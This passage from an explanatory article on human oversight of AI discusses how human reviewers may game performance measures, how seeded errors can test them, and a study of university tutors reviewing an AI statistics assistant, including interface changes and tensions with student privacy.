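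Fear encourages overseers to game the measures used to assess them. Mitchell and colleagues raise the concern of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. An overseer could wait a few seconds before each approval to seem thorough, or learn to recognize seeded errors by their style. The airport system records only whether screeners catch the fakes, so flagging almost everything would improve their scores. Designers can plant harmless look-alikes among the seeded errors to measure false alarms, and replace both regularly so that people can't memorize them.

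People may also dislike the safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users prefer systems without the features that reduce over-reliance. Tailoring can reduce this problem by limiting the extra effort to where a person needs it. Overseer A could record a judgment in advance only for password requests, and overseer B only for destructive commands.

### Repetitive work

Oversight can be dull even with a well-designed tool. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who were followed for three months as they checked an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors read anonymized conversations afterwards and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. They found the work repetitive, often couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, and missed the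 contact with students that they valued in tutoring.

In the last few weeks, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. They also received comments on their own reviews, and the researchers once revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback.

Tutors particularly valued the filter and the sharing page. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments mattered. Although they praised the sharing page, all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so. The study was small, had no comparison group and measured how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

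Some of these improvements could conflict with correcting blind spots. A filter lets overseers choose conversations that interest them, but they may use it to avoid the kinds they handle badly. A tool could let them choose most of their work and still include seeded errors and a random sample. Every audit or second review also exposes a student's conversation to another reader. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers' wish for more contact with students can conflict with students' privacy.

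In other respects, the two aims are compatible. One tutor wanted more frequent, real-time feedback on the reviews, which is what airport screeners get each time they report a threat. In the earlier workshops on AI grading, Faas and colleagues also found that overseers wanted a clear role and a better understanding of the AI's abilities. Telling overseers promptly whether they caught a seeded error could show them what the AI gets wrong and whether they are improving.

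But the tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one caught themselves objecting to a behavior in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements but not settle them. The university would have to decide what counts as a mistake before it could plant errors or distinguish a tutor's blind spot from a difference of opinion.
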